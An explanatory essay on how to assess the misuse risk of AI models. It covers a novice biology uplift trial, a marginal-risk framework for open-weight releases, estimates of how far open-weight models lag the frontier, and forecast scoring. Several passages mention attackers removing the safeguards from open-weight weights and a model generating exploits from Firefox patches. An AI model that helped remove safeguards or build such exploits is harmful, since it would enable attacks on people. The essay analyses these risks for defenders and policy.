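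*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 76 had access to the internet without AI tools. The other 77 also had the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use.

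The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with language models succeeded at all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with them and 55.3% of people without them succeeded. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). People with language models also tended to get further through each task, even if they didn't finish it.

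So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success at the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an analysis they had not planned in advance, which combined all five tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that the models had no effect.

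The study is weaker evidence about the next release. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since the study began. OpenAI's o3, which participants could use from the start, scores 147 on Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.

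Tests on a computer had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they measured, since a chatbot can answer a written question but can't do the physical lab work. A safety team that had only the computer results could greatly overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

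### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Participants in the trial who had no language models could still use search engines and YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single language model. The trial therefore measured something close to marginal risk, the harm that language models add beyond what existing tools allow.

Marginal risk is at the centre of the dispute over open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a way to assess it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps. For the fraudster with the fake invoices, they would look like this:

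1. **Specify the threat.** A fraudster downloads the model and uses it to write invoices.
2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Fraudsters already send fake invoices using templates and hosted models.
3. **List the existing defences.** Email filters and bank checks stop some of them.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Do more invoices get paid when fraudsters have the new model?
5. **Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.** A bookkeeper could phone the supplier before paying.
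6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** For example, nobody knows how many fraudsters would switch.

Many earlier studies of open models had skipped some of these steps, so they couldn't show whether open weights added risk. The 2024 assessment found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws and a considerable one for sexual images of real people. The first finding is probably out of date, because models have become much better at attacking software.

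Most of the disagreement is about what to compare a release with. Suppose a type of fraud would succeed 100 times a year without AI, 150 times with existing models, and 160 times after a new open-weight release. The new model adds 60 frauds a year compared with a world without AI, but only 10 a year compared with existing models. If a rival is about to release an equally good model in a month, the new model arguably adds less than one fraud in total, because the 10 extra frauds a year would start a month later anyway.

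Each answer is correct for a different question. The smallest figure suits a developer who can't influence its rivals. But small increases compound, as Bengio and colleagues warn, so a regulator who can set rules for all developers should use a comparison that includes the combined effect of those increases.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. They still recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for equally capable hosted ones, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. They also want developers to test what a skilled attacker could make the model do through further training. Comparing the two kinds of model as released would therefore understate the difference in risk. A fair comparison sets the open-weight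 model without its safeguards against the hosted model with its filters, monitoring and bans in place.

The framework comes jointly from Concordia AI, a non-profit-style enterprise, and Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, so its support for stricter limits is more persuasive than its account of the benefits.

One of those benefits is defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open weights can help a company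 with skilled engineers, but not that they can help a hospital, which may have nobody to run the model.

### How long before anyone can download it

Much of the marginal risk of a hosted release depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average was four months.

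That test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns Epoch AI uses to represent uncertainty in the scores. If it must instead have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be even larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best hosted models.

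Hacking ability has its own lag between frontier and open-weight models, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared earlier models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026.

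| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
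| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag in hacking is growing or shrinking, but in all of them it is well under a year.

AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders. If the lag is six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos, which was previewed on 7 April 2026, would arrive in October or November. Companies that had to wait for Claude Fable 5 in June would have only four or five months to prepare.

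The estimate could easily be too early, because Mythos was an unusually large step. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models instead follow the longer trend, which Mythos beat by about seven months, they would reach Mythos's level around May or June 2027. It would still be sensible to prepare for the earlier date, since being ready too late is much worse than being ready too soon.

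A developer can also change the release date. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let selected security partners test the model, then gave more people hosted access, and released the weights last. This gave defenders some time, but the model remained dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

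### Why capability does not date the harm

The release of an open-weight model makes harm possible, but that harm may come much later or not at all. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an attack, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-protected company. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and skilled people to run them. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to benefit first, although such a group could remove the safeguards and share the modified model with everyone else.

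Hardware becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Price matters too. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

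Even cheap, capable models may go unused for a while, as the slow adoption on criminal forums suggests. Harm can also occur before the weights are released, if someone gets around the safeguards of a hosted model. The open-weight lag therefore helps estimate only when a capability becomes available to a given group of attackers. A forecast for attacks on software also needs, at a minimum, estimates of how quickly those attackers will adopt the capability and how many of the flaws defenders will have fixed by then.

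### Do developers check their predictions?

Developers publish much more testing when they release a model than they do afterwards. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected developers' own evaluations of issues such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, and counted 1,302 instances at release (87%) and 191 afterwards (13%).

The share of real evaluations published at release is probably lower than 87%, because the total of 1,302 appears to include categories in which a developer reported nothing. The study scores 186 release reports in seven categories each, and 186 × 7 is exactly 1,302.

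The later reports tended to be more thorough but came too late to help people choose a model. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for instance, appeared a year and a half after its release. The later reports also don't check predictions, because a bias score describes how a model behaves in a test, and a second score six months later doesn't show whether anyone was harmed in the meantime. The survey excludes tests for biological risks, so it can't show how often developers return to them.

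A forecast that others can check names an event, a period and a probability, such as "a 10% chance of a confirmed attack with this model on a hospital within a year". A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the 10% forecast would score 0.01 if there was no attack and 0.81 if there was one. One good score could be luck, but a developer that published 30 such forecasts would soon have a track record.

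Annual totals of AI incidents are harder to forecast and score than they look. Past totals keep changing, so a forecaster has to specify which date's count will be used. Testing a method on past years is less convincing than a real forecast, because its designer already knew roughly how those years turned out. Three past totals inside a method's "90%" ranges would prove little, since ranges that were right only 70% of the time would contain all three about a third of the time. Even an excellent forecast of the total might have predicted press coverage rather than harm.

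The best scored forecasts concern the biology trial rather than incidents. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the trial's main result.

| | Internet only | With language models | Predicted or actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
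| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists came closest on the ratio, which matters more for marginal risk. They expected far too many novices to succeed but a fairly small effect from the models. The trial's estimate of the ratio is too imprecise to show which prediction was right, because its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and includes all three.

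Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecast was 0.7% if a later trial were to find success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, so forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to roughly double the risk. That relationship is a judgment that nobody can check against past outbreaks.

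For repeat trials, the forecasters' median prediction for success with language models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are cautious, given that the models' test scores have often risen faster than forecasters expected. Repeating the trial with current models would be a useful test of the forecasts, but it would need many more than 153 people to distinguish a 7% success rate from 5%.
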